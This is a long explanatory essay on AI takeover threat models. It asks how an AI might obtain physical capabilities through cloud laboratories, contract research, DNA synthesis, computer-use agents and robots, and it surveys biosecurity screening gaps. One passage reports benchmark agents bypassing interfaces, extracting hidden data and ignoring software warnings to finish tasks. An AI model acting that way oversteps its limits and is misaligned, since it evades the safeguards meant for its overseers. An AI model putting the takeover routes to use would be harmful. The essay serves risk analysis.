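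John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thought computing power would limit such a takeover. A large enough swarm would need huge numbers of advanced chips, which are scarce and subject to export restrictions, and he expected the agents to need human help to get them. Kevin Hamlen of the University of Texas at Dallas made a similar point about criminals using AI. Thickstun's objection is most damaging to Karnofsky's argument, which depends on hundreds of millions of copies. Clymer's AI partly avoids it by keeping only a small force on the internet and running most of its computation in its developer's own data centres. The agents might also need very little human help, since anyone can rent a server remotely, but renting enough servers to matter would be harder to hide.

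Several of the experts thought that control of the whole internet was the wrong thing to worry about. Moshe Vardi of Rice University told CBS News that an attack larger than the one on Hugging Face could be a disaster without affecting the whole internet, and he most feared an industrial accident caused by an out-of-control AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also doubted that agents could paralyse the internet, but accepted that they might cut off a region by shutting down a power station. These are serious digital dangers but not takeovers, because the AI would still depend on people for electricity and repairs.

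In June, Amodei had written that models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview already posed serious risks to computer security, that biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from AI acting autonomously might not be far behind. This sequence does not include robots. But turning a digital danger into a biological one takes laboratory work, and how soon it could happen depends partly on how much of that work an AI can order remotely.

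## 2023 to 2026: Laboratories and workshops that take orders over the internet

A program without hands can already get some laboratory work done by ordering it from companies over the internet. The most automated of these companies run cloud laboratories, where customers order experiments remotely and robots do most of the handling. *What are Cloud Labs?* (Ireland, 2022) describes researchers programming whole experiments from a web browser, while software links the instruments, the liquid-handling robots and the magnetic conveyor belts between them.

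### From instructions to results

*Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025), a study of export controls, describes how a typical cloud laboratory handles an order. The customer creates a profile with personal details, an employer or university, and a means of payment. The provider's software then helps the customer plan the experiment in detail and turns the plan into code that the machines can run. Some customers send in their own samples, and others use the provider's stock of chemicals and biological materials. Once the robots start, the customer can usually watch the data arrive and change the instructions partway through. At the end, the laboratory delivers a report and sometimes ships the physical products.

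Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, runs a cloud laboratory in Boston. Each instrument there has its own cart with a robot arm, according to Smith, Wong and colleagues in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. One cart dispenses liquids, for example, while others keep samples warm or measure how brightly they glow. A track carries samples from cart to cart, and scheduling software runs many workflows at the same time. The samples travel in flat plastic plates of a standard format, with rows of tiny wells that serve as test tubes.

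These plates let the laboratory avoid most of the difficulty behind Moravec's paradox. The robots that struggled with children's blocks in the 1970s had to find them first, whereas an arm on one of Ginkgo's carts picks up the same shape from the same place every time. Ginkgo's engineers simplified the task instead of building a more skilful robot. Drexler had the same idea for his assemblers.

People do the work that nobody has standardised. Ginkgo's staff prepare the chemicals, load them, and unload the used plates. Brockmann and colleagues add that customers still need laboratory experience to set a sensible goal for an experiment and foresee where it might fail. Remote customers also can't watch an experiment in person, so they can't check its quality as often or catch mistakes as soon. No suitable robots exist for some techniques.

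Ordering an experiment is harder than filling in a web form. *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Emerald Cloud Lab and Ginkgo each use their own software for specifying experiments. A new customer has to adapt the procedure to that software and to the available instruments, with help from the company's staff. The essay quotes the biosecurity specialist Tessa Alexanian, who said that getting started looked more like "establish a client relationship" than "open an account and make an order".

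### Other ways to order physical work

*The Risks and Rewards of Embodying Artificial Intelligence with Cloud-Based Laboratories*, a 2025 journal article, calls an AI connected to such a laboratory "embodied." The word is partly apt, because the AI can send text to have work done on physical material and get measurements back. Unlike a person, though, the AI can't move around, and it can do only what the provider's machines and staff will do.

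Cloud laboratories are also a small, recent part of a larger market. Anyone who can write an email and pay an invoice has long been able to hire others to do physical work.

| Service | What the customer sends | Who does the work | What comes back | What might expose misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud laboratory | Coded instructions, sometimes samples | Robots, with staff preparing and loading | Data, sometimes products | Logs, and staff who help set up the experiment |
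| Contract research firm | A description of the work | Skilled people | Data or materials | Scientists who understand what they are doing |
| DNA synthesis company | A genetic sequence as text | Synthesis machines and their operators | DNA in a vial | Checks on the sequence and the customer |
| Machining or 3D-printing service | A design file | Machine tools or printers and their operators | A solid part | The shape of the part, if it gives away the purpose |

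Contract research firms are the most flexible, because a skilled person can follow unusual instructions and improvise when a step fails. Freethink's *Cloud labs are the “ghost kitchens” of science* says that these firms still rely heavily on skilled labour, unlike cloud laboratories. The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum rates contract firms a bigger biological worry than cloud laboratories. Cloud laboratories are best at running one procedure thousands of times, but much of the work that could be misused is fiddly and done in small amounts.

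DNA synthesis companies sell something narrower but closer to a direct conversion of information into matter, because the sequence in the customer's file fully determines the product. Machining companies do something similar with metal and plastic, and several automatically quote a price for an uploaded design and ship the part within days. Building a machine still requires assembling the parts, and for a one-off design a person usually does that.

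### Language models in charge of experiments

The best-known early demonstration was Coscientist, which Boiko and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2023. They gave GPT-4 access to web search, a tool for running code, and laboratory equipment manuals, then asked it to carry out two reactions that join carbon atoms. It looked up suitable conditions, worked out the volumes and wrote code for a liquid-handling robot. When part of the code failed, it used the manual to correct the mistake. People still moved the plates between instruments by hand. Chemists had used both reactions for decades, so this tested whether a language model could carry out an experiment, not whether it could discover anything.

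*GPT-Lab* (2023) describes another robotic chemistry laboratory run by a GPT model. The model's output was often wrong, so the developers had to add programmed checks and make it try again, which significantly raised the cost.

By 2026 the checks worked much better. On 5 February, OpenAI announced in *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that GPT-5 had designed thousands of experiments for Ginkgo's laboratory to find a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. The reaction takes place in a liquid that contains the protein-making machinery of broken-up bacteria, DNA that encodes the protein, and many other chemicals. These ingredients affect one another, so the best mixture is hard to work out in advance. The researchers chose a protein that glows, so an instrument could measure how much each mixture had made.

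GPT-5 designed one plate at a time, with 78 mixtures and four copies of each. A checking program rejected any design that the laboratory couldn't physically run, and the researchers asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as they needed because some always failed. The robots then filled the wells, left the mixtures to react, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow. GPT-5 received the results, wrote its conclusions in a laboratory notebook and designed the next round.

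After six rounds over six months, the best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the best published one, and made 27% more protein per litre. Smith and colleagues report 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures in one passage, and more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures in another. OpenAI's announcement uses the larger figures.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' instructions, so GPT-5 chose ingredients and amounts within a fixed procedure. In the first round, copies of the same mixture gave such different results that the staff had to remake some of the chemical stocks and test them by hand. They also bought ingredients that GPT-5 suggested. Results jumped in the fourth round, after the staff had improved the DNA and the bacterial extract and given GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the $698 mixture.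 No human team or simpler optimisation program tackled the same problem with the same materials, so we can't separate these causes.

The record also depended partly on manual work, because the $422 figure comes from small tubes that the team tested by hand. In the robots' plates, the same mixture made only about a tenth as much protein per litre, probably because less oxygen reached it. The researchers then tried another of their best mixtures on twelve other proteins, and it made enough of six to show up on a standard test. OpenAI acknowledged that the work covered a single protein and that people had to handle the chemicals and improve the procedure. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* called the limitations significant.

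Only two of the 480 plates had seriously flawed designs. In one, GPT-5 made a unit conversion error, and every well contained just two sugars. The researchers discovered the error only after the laboratory had run the plate. The checking program tested whether the robots could carry out a design, but it could not assess whether the design made sense or what the experiment was for.

This work suits AI because, as in programming, each attempt gets a score automatically. Laboratory robots can therefore supply the feedback that most physical tasks lacked, as long as an instrument can measure success. Success is easy to measure for a glowing protein but much harder for a medicine, whose effect on patients may take years to show.

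### A trial with 153 novices

An AI could also do laboratory work by instructing a person with no laboratory training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps such people. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

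Participants received safety training but no instruction in the techniques. They had to measure tiny volumes of liquid accurately, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure genetic material. Growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus made up the core sequence, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed.

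With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned, AI appeared to make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People in the AI group also tended to get further through each task, and those who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner.

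The result is usually read as evidence that hands-on skill is a barrier, and some details support this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if people learn to handle cells by watching somebody do it. The AI group became less confident that AI was helping between the second week and the eighth, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

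But growing cells, which experts had expected to depend heavily on hands-on skill, was the easier part. More than half of the internet group managed it without AI. Far fewer people assembled the DNA, which also required analysing sequences and choosing the right materials. The AI models often got both wrong. Some of the difficulty was therefore in reasoning. Later models reason much better, so a repeat of the trial with 2026 models might well show a larger benefit.

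The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to combine the steps into one continuous process. But participants also couldn't study at home or ask anybody for help, as a determined person would. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst a leading model could help someone do. The result is even weaker evidence about a takeover story such as Clymer's, in which the AI hires trained biologists who already have the skills these novices lacked.

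### Checks on orders and customers

Cloud laboratories could use the same safeguards as DNA companies by screening orders for hazards, verifying customers' identities, and agreeing on common standards so that a customer refused by one provider can't go to another. The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum recommends checking the experimental procedure as well as any DNA involved. Brockmann and colleagues warn that the limited screening in use might not deter a determined customer able to hide their identity and intentions.

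The Australia Group, an informal body whose 43 participants coordinate export controls on materials and equipment relevant to chemical and biological weapons, lists many items that need an export licence. Sending a listed sample to a cloud laboratory in another country may require a licence, and so may sending the results back. But Brockmann and colleagues note that most of what a cloud laboratory produces is early-stage research, which could be exempt as basic science. Many young companies in the field also know little about these rules.

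In April 2025 the policy institute RAND examined how remotely operated laboratories could help people with bad intentions, and counted 15 organisations running such laboratories worldwide. According to the Effective Altruism Forum essay, most of the 15 appear to be private companies' internal facilities, and outside scientists can hire only a handful. Brockmann and colleagues concluded that someone trying to misuse such a laboratory could get help only with developing and testing a weapon. Making the weapon in large amounts would probably attract attention, and turning it into something usable would remain a separate and difficult job.

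Governments have focused more on DNA orders. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a strategy from June 2026, gives a good reason: the company learns from each order what the customer wants and who the customer is, and it can check both before shipping anything.

In the United States, screening began as voluntary advice in 2010, and *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces how it became a condition of federal research money. Under the framework the White House released in April 2024, federally funded life scientists could buy synthetic DNA, and benchtop machines that make it, only from companies that screened their orders. In May 2025, an executive order directed agencies to revise or replace the framework, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records, and for more than a year it was unclear what would follow.

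The framework's definition of worrying DNA was due to broaden on 13 October 2026. Companies were then to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, as well as those that resemble an entry on a government list. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance on how to do this had not appeared.

By November 2026 the executive branch had a new DNA screening policy, but it covers only federally funded science, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend the rules to everyone else and says the text of a suitable law already exists. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, found support for a law from both parties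 and the industry, but named congressional gridlock as an obstacle. In June, researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping in an *Open Letter* that GEN published (2026).

The European Union, the United Kingdom and New Zealand have also made screening part of their biosecurity policy. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that many DNA companies elsewhere, particularly in poorer countries, have no legal duty to screen. Hopkins thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to follow them.

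By 2030, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad and colleagues, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Even if the industry meets both targets, some providers will still be selling without adequate checks.

### What an AI could get done this way

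In Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, an AI goes from mail-order laboratory materials to its own molecular machinery in about a week. GPT-5 and Ginkgo took six months to improve one recipe. Even their last three rounds, the quickest, averaged nearly three weeks each. People caused part of the delay, but each reaction also needed most of a day to run, and faster thinking doesn't shorten that. A cloud laboratory can run thousands of reactions side by side, though this helps much less when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

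It would also be hard to hide dangerous work in a cloud laboratory. There are few of them, and Emerald's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year. The machines log what they do, and staff who help to set up an experiment will ask what it is for. Someone who wanted secrecy could instead buy a liquid-handling robot for about $16,000 and control it with free software, but somebody would have to load it, repair it and know enough biology to notice when the results were wrong.

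Most of these obstacles exist because the industry is young. Providers talk to each customer at length partly because their software is awkward and their machines are inflexible, and they will presumably try to fix both. If they succeed, new customers will need less help, prices will fall, and fewer employees will see each order. Deliberate checks on procedures and customers would then have to replace the scrutiny that orders now get as a by-product of poor software. The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum rates the present risk as low but favours building safeguards now for this reason.

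For now, contract research firms make it easier to cause physical harm through a computer than cloud laboratories do, and they did so before language models existed. A firm's scientists can carry out almost any procedure for a customer they have never met. With language models, a customer who isn't a scientist can write a competent order, and the customer can also be an AI. The firm's staff, bank or suppliers can still refuse, which is why the AIs in the takeover stories order through respectable companies. Customer checks are weaker against a real company whose employees don't know who is directing it.

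Cloud laboratories expand what an AI can learn more than what it can make. An AI that designs proteins or materials needs to find out which designs work, and robots can test thousands of them without a scientist at the bench. Making a large, dangerous quantity of anything still takes a factory, and using it takes people or machines outside the laboratory. Setting up a contract research order mostly takes office work, such as opening an account, filling in forms, uploading files and answering emails.

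## 2024 to 2026: AI learns to use a screen, mouse and keyboard

Office work of this kind mostly happens on screens designed for human eyes and hands. An AI can do it through computer use, which means operating ordinary software by looking at the screen and sending mouse and keyboard actions. Anthropic released a test version in October 2024. By November 2026, users of a consumer app could describe a chore and have the AI do the clicking, typing and form-filling, according to Google's *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac*.

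An agent using a computer faces a simpler version of a robot's problem. Like a robot moving a bishop across a chessboard, it has to see the current state, find its target, act at the right place, notice the result and recover from mistakes. The screen is much easier to work with than the chessboard, because it is flat and evenly lit, buttons don't slip or break, and an undo command reverses many errors. Agents still didn't find screens easy at first, so hands, friction and weight can't be the only things that make sensorimotor skill hard for machines.

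### One turn of the loop

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the research group XLANG Lab, includes a task in which the agent must open a hotel's booking page and select the Deluxe Suite. The agent's model receives a screenshot, the instruction and a record of earlier steps, then writes a short piece of text, such as a command to click 812 pixels from the left edge and 430 from the top. Ordinary software moves the pointer there, clicks, waits three seconds and takes a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats.

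The agent can't see the screen between screenshots. On this booking page, a promotional pop-up that a person would close without thinking keeps moving while the model works out what to do. The model recognises the pop-up and correctly locates its close button in the screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the click arrives.

Agents can miss on a still screen too. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes an early phone agent that could identify the right button and still fail because its coordinates were slightly off. Dragging is harder than clicking because the agent must press at one point, hold, and release at another, usually without seeing the screen in between. A missed drag may also put a file in someone else's folder, whereas a missed click often does nothing.

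The loop is also slow. A person watches the screen continuously, but the agent needs a new picture and another run of the model each time it checks the screen. Developers can save time by letting the model send several actions at once, but the later actions are then based on an older picture.

On long tasks, agents lose track of what they have seen. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) describes an agent that deletes its ten oldest screenshots whenever it has accumulated twenty, losing anything in them that it hasn't put into words. One *OSWorld 2.0* task asks for an expense claim that draws on a policy document, email receipts, bank charges and an old report. Agents found most of the evidence, but some of the amounts they submitted no longer matched it. In another task, chat messages change the purchasing rules twice while the agent is working, and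 agents often kept following the old rules.

### Typing commands instead

The same models can also work at a command line, where the user types instructions and reads text in reply, or through programming interfaces, which let one program send requests to another. At the command line, moving a file takes one line that names the file and the destination folder, regardless of where the file's icon is on the screen. The command also returns an exit code, a number that shows whether it worked.

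This explains much of why one model could be strong with commands and weak at clicking. It can copy a file name exactly from text it has just read, but it has to estimate where to click from a picture. It has also learned from an enormous amount of published code and documentation, while very few people publish screen recordings that show where they clicked and why. But according to *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), the consequences of commands tend to be larger and harder to reverse than those of clicks, which is a drawback for safety.

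One command can also replace dozens of clicks, each of which could go wrong. *HybridCUA* (2026) warns of cascading errors when agents click through repetitive work that a short script could do. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports that on 45 phone tasks that researchers picked because they suit commands, agents that typed commands averaged 10.7 steps and agents that used the screen averaged 18.6. No screen agent succeeded more than 11% of the time on tasks that involved several apps.

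Those tasks favoured typing by design. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of agent more fairly, using the same goals and checks for both on 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs. The best screen agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command-line agent, running the newer GPT-5.5, completed 48.2%, and GPT-5.4 completed 24.3% when it had to use commands.

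Screen agents won largely because the researchers limited the other agents to a ready-made set of commands for each program and didn't let them write their own code or edit files directly. These commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the checks. After the researchers added missing commands, using their knowledge of how the tasks would be scored, success rose to 69.3%. Agents in the real world face no such restriction, so the experiment understates what text access offers. But it also shows that much software built for people can be fully operated only through the screen.

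Commands were clearly faster. GPT-5.5 took about three minutes per task with commands, while GPT-5.4 took more than seven and a half on screen. *OpenComputer* (2026) shows the same trade-off on 343 other tasks, where screen agents succeeded more often but took at least twice as long. Agents can also combine the two. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), an agent that had learned to use both the screen and a command line solved 41 more of 244 tasks with both than with the screen alone.

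### From 12% to 86% on short tasks

XLANG Lab published the original *OSWorld*, a set of 369 tasks on real computers, in April 2024. The tasks involve everyday programs such as browsers, spreadsheets and image editors, and a script checks the computer's final state. In the first results on XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* website, people completed 72.36% of the tasks and the best model completed 12.24%. The models struggled mainly to locate things on the screen and to understand how the software worked. The people were computer science students new to the programs, so 72% is not an expert's score.

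Agents passed that mark within two years. GPT-5.4 reached 75.0% in March 2026, up from 47.3% for OpenAI's previous model, according to Digitalic's *GPT-5.4 supera l'uomo nei task desktop*. By June, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.4%, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% on 1 August, working only through the screen. On such short tasks, the old gap between AI's skill with text and its skill with a mouse has nearly closed. A table from R&D World (2026) gives Opus 4.8 83.4% on OSWorld and 82.7% on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, though scores on different tests can't be compared closely.

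The recent OSWorld scores come from a version released in July 2025, for which the developers fixed more than 300 problems with the instructions and scoring, so the 12% and 86% scores are not from quite the same test. Digitalic also reports that, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, an agent can do about 15% of the tasks from the command line alone and can use Python scripts as a shortcut in about another 30%. Some of the rise may therefore reflect better programming. But an agent that failed all the remaining tasks, which offer no such shortcut, could score only about 45%, so better programming alone cannot explain a score of 86%.

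In September 2026, the education consultant Leon Furze (2026) concluded in *Computer Using AI is Solved*, based on his own use of two new models, that computer use was mostly solved. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026), a stricter test from the same month, divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and scores agents' progress through them. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld, and mistaken clicks were still a typical failure.

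### Why long tasks are so much harder

The median OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* has 108 tasks, including visa applications, video editing and accounting, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. Each task has about 27 checkpoints. One score is the share of tasks in which the AI passes every checkpoint, and the other, a partial score, is the average share of checkpoints it passes.

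In the developers' tests, the best configuration of Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit. It cost about $72 per task, including the tasks it failed. The developers broke down some models' results by task length, and none of those models completed any task that takes a skilled person more than 163 minutes.

Simple arithmetic explains a good deal of this. Suppose a task takes 50 actions, each succeeds with probability p, one failure ruins the task, and the actions are independent. Then the chance of completing the task is p^50:

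- 98% reliability per action gives 0.98^50 ≈ 36%
- 99% gives 0.99^50 ≈ 61%
- 99.5% gives 0.995^50 ≈ 78%

An agent that makes half as many errors therefore looks much better on long tasks, but even a small remaining error rate means it will almost always fail at very long ones.

Opus 4.8 scored about 83.5% on OSWorld, where tasks take about 30 actions, so by this arithmetic roughly 99.4% of its actions were free of a fatal mistake. On *OSWorld 2.0* it averaged about 190 actions when it sent them one at a time. At the same reliability it should have completed 0.994^190 ≈ 32% of the tasks, but it completed 18.5%. The greater length of the tasks would therefore account for most of the drop. This is only a rough estimate, because actions are not independent. For example, an agent that misreads a rule at the start will make the same mistake on every form.

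Repairing mistakes helps as much as avoiding them. An agent that is 98% reliable on each action and notices and fixes half of its errors does as well as one that is 99% reliable and fixes none. Over 50 actions, those repairs raise its chance of success from 36% to 61%. People constantly correct themselves when they use a computer, but the agents in *OSWorld 2.0* spent less than 7% of their activity on recovery and repair, and often submitted their work without checking it. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore attributes the agents' failures mainly to lost information and missing checks, and relatively little to basic clicking.

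Moravec's paradox reappears within this benchmark. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11% were also easy for the agents and 44% were hard, mostly because they required reacting quickly or looking at a finished picture or video. In software engineering, how long a task takes a person predicts fairly well whether an AI can do it. Clymer's short timelines relied mainly on that trend, which may be a poor guide to work in ordinary office programs.

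### Newer scores on the long tasks

Several companies published higher scores after the summer. The company Steel warns that its leaderboard mixes results from different task versions, graders and testers. Vellum reproduces the figures that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.1.

| Model | Who ran the test | Tasks completed in full | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The benchmark's developers | 20.6% | 54.8% |
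| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta, its developer | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, which helped to create the benchmark | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, its developer | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, its developer | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, its developer, on an offline subset of the tasks | – | 72.6% |

OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra includes partial credit, so comparing it with the 20.6% from June would make progress look several times faster than it was. The nearest equivalent from June is 54.8%, though it covers a different set of tasks. The two rows for Opus 5 differ by eight points in full completion, which shows how much the testing arrangements matter. Anthropic has acknowledged that it modified tasks and grading for its test of Fable 5.1. Agents probably completed between 30% and 40% of these tasks by the autumn of 2026, a large improvement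 in a few months but still far short of a dependable office worker. The newest benchmark, OS-Omni, covers phones as well as computers, and Ellis reports in *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* that agents still lag well behind people on long tasks.

### What weak screen skill holds back

An agent that can't reliably click through an office program can still write software, send email, rent servers, argue with people and look for security flaws, because it can do all of that through text. Even in *OSWorld 2.0*, designed to test screen use, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, programming interfaces and files. Weak screen skills therefore do little to limit the harm an agent could do through code or conversation.

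Difficulty using a screen, mouse and keyboard limits AI agents more in other tasks. Many older business systems have no programming interface, and phone apps often restrict outside access, according to The Decoder's account of Microsoft research. Opening a bank account or registering a company online often means filling in forms on websites that try to keep automated programs out. The benchmark doesn't measure how well agents cope with such obstacles, because its developers built their own copies of 31 web services, partly to avoid being blocked by real ones. Agents may therefore do worse on the real web than on the benchmark.

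How much the unreliability matters depends on what the agent is trying to do. A fraudster can use an agent that fails 60% of the time, since little is lost when an attempt fails and thousands of others can run alongside it. An AI that runs a respectable-looking company for months, as in Clymer's story, has to avoid submitting the wrong tax form or losing track of what it told a supplier. Karnofsky's argument assumed AIs that could do roughly what a remote worker can do, and in late 2026 they fell short of that on the screen-based part of the job. Human helpers could do some of this work, such as filling in forms, but each one might notice something odd.

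Screens also contain many of the safeguards meant for people, such as warnings, confirmation boxes and buttons that stay grey until somebody has approved a payment. Google's Mac app, for example, asks the user to approve key actions. But an agent may skip these safeguards if it has another way to reach its goal. Across 216 runs in *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks, and in about 14% they extracted information that the program kept hidden from users. One agent repeatedly shut down a word processor and ignored its warnings about recovering documents so that it could continue. Nothing suggests that these agents meant harm. They took the shortest route to finishing the task.

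### Compared with progress in robotics

Computer use has improved much faster than robots' handling of objects, and robots still can't reliably tidy a room. By 2026 a general-purpose model could click on a target by writing its coordinates as text. Aggarwal and Welleck point out that two years earlier, agents could not click precisely and depended on labels drawn over the screenshot or on a separate model to find the target. They also tested the same model with screen control and with direct text commands on four kinds of task, and the two scores were within four points of each other on each kind.

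Software offers far better conditions for learning. Every program already records where its buttons are, so developers can generate millions of labelled screenshots automatically. They can run thousands of copies of a computer at once, check the result with a script and reset everything in seconds. Plentiful data and easily obtained feedback also best explained the order in which earlier abilities arrived.

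Aggarwal and Welleck expect robotics to develop the same way, with simulators providing the labels, practice and scores. They entered one screen-using agent in four research competitions, changing only the software it operated. The tasks included finding a way through a simulated building and marking a drawer handle in a 3D scan, and the agent came first, second, third and sixth. The results suggest that skill with screens carries over to seeing and navigating, but none of the tasks involved touching anything. A simulator also gives a robot only an imitation of friction, weight and soft materials, whereas an agent that practises in a copy of a spreadsheet is practising the real task.

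They say the main difference between the two problems is time, because screens often stay still while the physical world keeps moving. Screen agents also have trouble with quick changes, as the drifting pop-up showed, but on long tasks keeping track of information is a bigger problem for them. An agent fast enough to close that pop-up would have part of what a robot needs to catch a falling cup, and it could operate the many cameras, vehicles and machines that people already control from a screen.

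## 2024 to 2026: What robots can do and how fast they are improving

Catching the cup would also take an arm and fingers. Most companies now building general-purpose robots control them with models that grew out of language models. Google began this in July 2023 with RT-2, a language model that accepted pictures as well as text and that researchers had trained to produce robot movements. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a test in which researchers put a Coke can on a counter with photographs of Snoop Dogg, Tom Cruise and Taylor Swift, and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did, although she was not in its robot training data. The model had learned her face from the internet and how to move a can from recordings of robots.

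Google called RT-2 a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs motor commands. Most developers have copied the method, starting with a model trained on internet text and pictures, then training it on demonstrations by people operating robots, often with some video or simulation as well.

### How π0.7 turns pictures into movement

The startup Physical Intelligence published an unusually detailed account of its model π0.7 in April 2026. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with about 5 billion adjustable values. About 4 billion come from Gemma 3, a Google model already trained on text and images, and another 860 million belong to a smaller part that produces the robot's movements.

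The model receives the current position of the robot's joints and pictures from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist. It also gets frames from the past few seconds, which help it keep track of what has happened. It then outputs 50 commands for the arms, which is one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot executes only the first 15 or 25 before switching to a new plan based on newer pictures. It can therefore correct itself two or three times a second, whereas a screen-using agent may wait several seconds between screenshots.

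An instruction such as "clean the kitchen" is too vague to determine a robot's next second of movement, so a second model breaks it into steps, such as opening the fridge door. These steps still don't specify how to grip the handle, so an image generator can draw what the cameras should show a few seconds later. π0.7 is then meant to generate movements that lead from the current view to the drawn one.

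Much of the training data comes from people steering robots by remote control. The company added recordings of earlier models, including their failures, along with first-person video of people doing tasks and material from the web. A model that imitated all of this equally would average the clumsy attempts with the skilful ones. To prevent that, staff labelled the robot recordings with their length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot works, its operators ask for quality 5 and no mistakes. In a laundry test, models trained without these labels sometimes got worse as the company added recordings of mixed quality, while models trained with the labels kept improving.

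### Folding a shirt with unfamiliar arms

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model succeeded 80% of the time at folding shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, although the company had collected no laundry recordings on them. Most of its laundry recordings came from small, light robots, while the UR5e arms are longer, much heavier and harder to steer precisely. The model adapted its grip to the arms, taking hold of the cloth from directly above instead of at an angle. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of practice steering robots, succeeded 80.6% of the time when they first tried the task on these arms.

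This is impressive, but the comparison is with people remotely controlling two-fingered grippers on their first attempts. Someone folding a shirt by hand would hardly ever fail.

π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, and 60 to 80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a new robot. Simple new tasks, such as wiping a pair of headphones, can work straight away, but longer ones don't. To cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, which takes several stages and up to five minutes, the robot needs a person to talk it through the steps. The company can then use those spoken instructions to train a model that gives them automatically, and the robot does about as well with the model as with the person.

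Physical Intelligence ran all of these tests itself. Ai and colleagues also admit that their dataset is so large that they can't always tell whether a task is really new. More broadly, Chen (2026) argues in *Position* that a success rate doesn't show whether a robot succeeded because its model has learned something general about how objects behave or because the scene resembles one in its recordings. Changing the scene would show which explanation is right.

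### The 100,000-year data gap

Language models learned from text that people had written for other reasons, but people don't normally record how their joints move when they wash dishes. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Ken Goldberg (2025), a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of the package-sorting robot company Ambi Robotics, compared the data available for each. Using standard rates for converting words and images into time, he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to get through the data used to train a leading model. The largest reported robot dataset held about one year of recordings.

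The text part is easy to reproduce. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion fragments of text, or roughly 11 trillion words. For someone reading 250 words a minute day and night,

11 trillion ÷ 250 = 44 billion minutes ≈ 84,000 years

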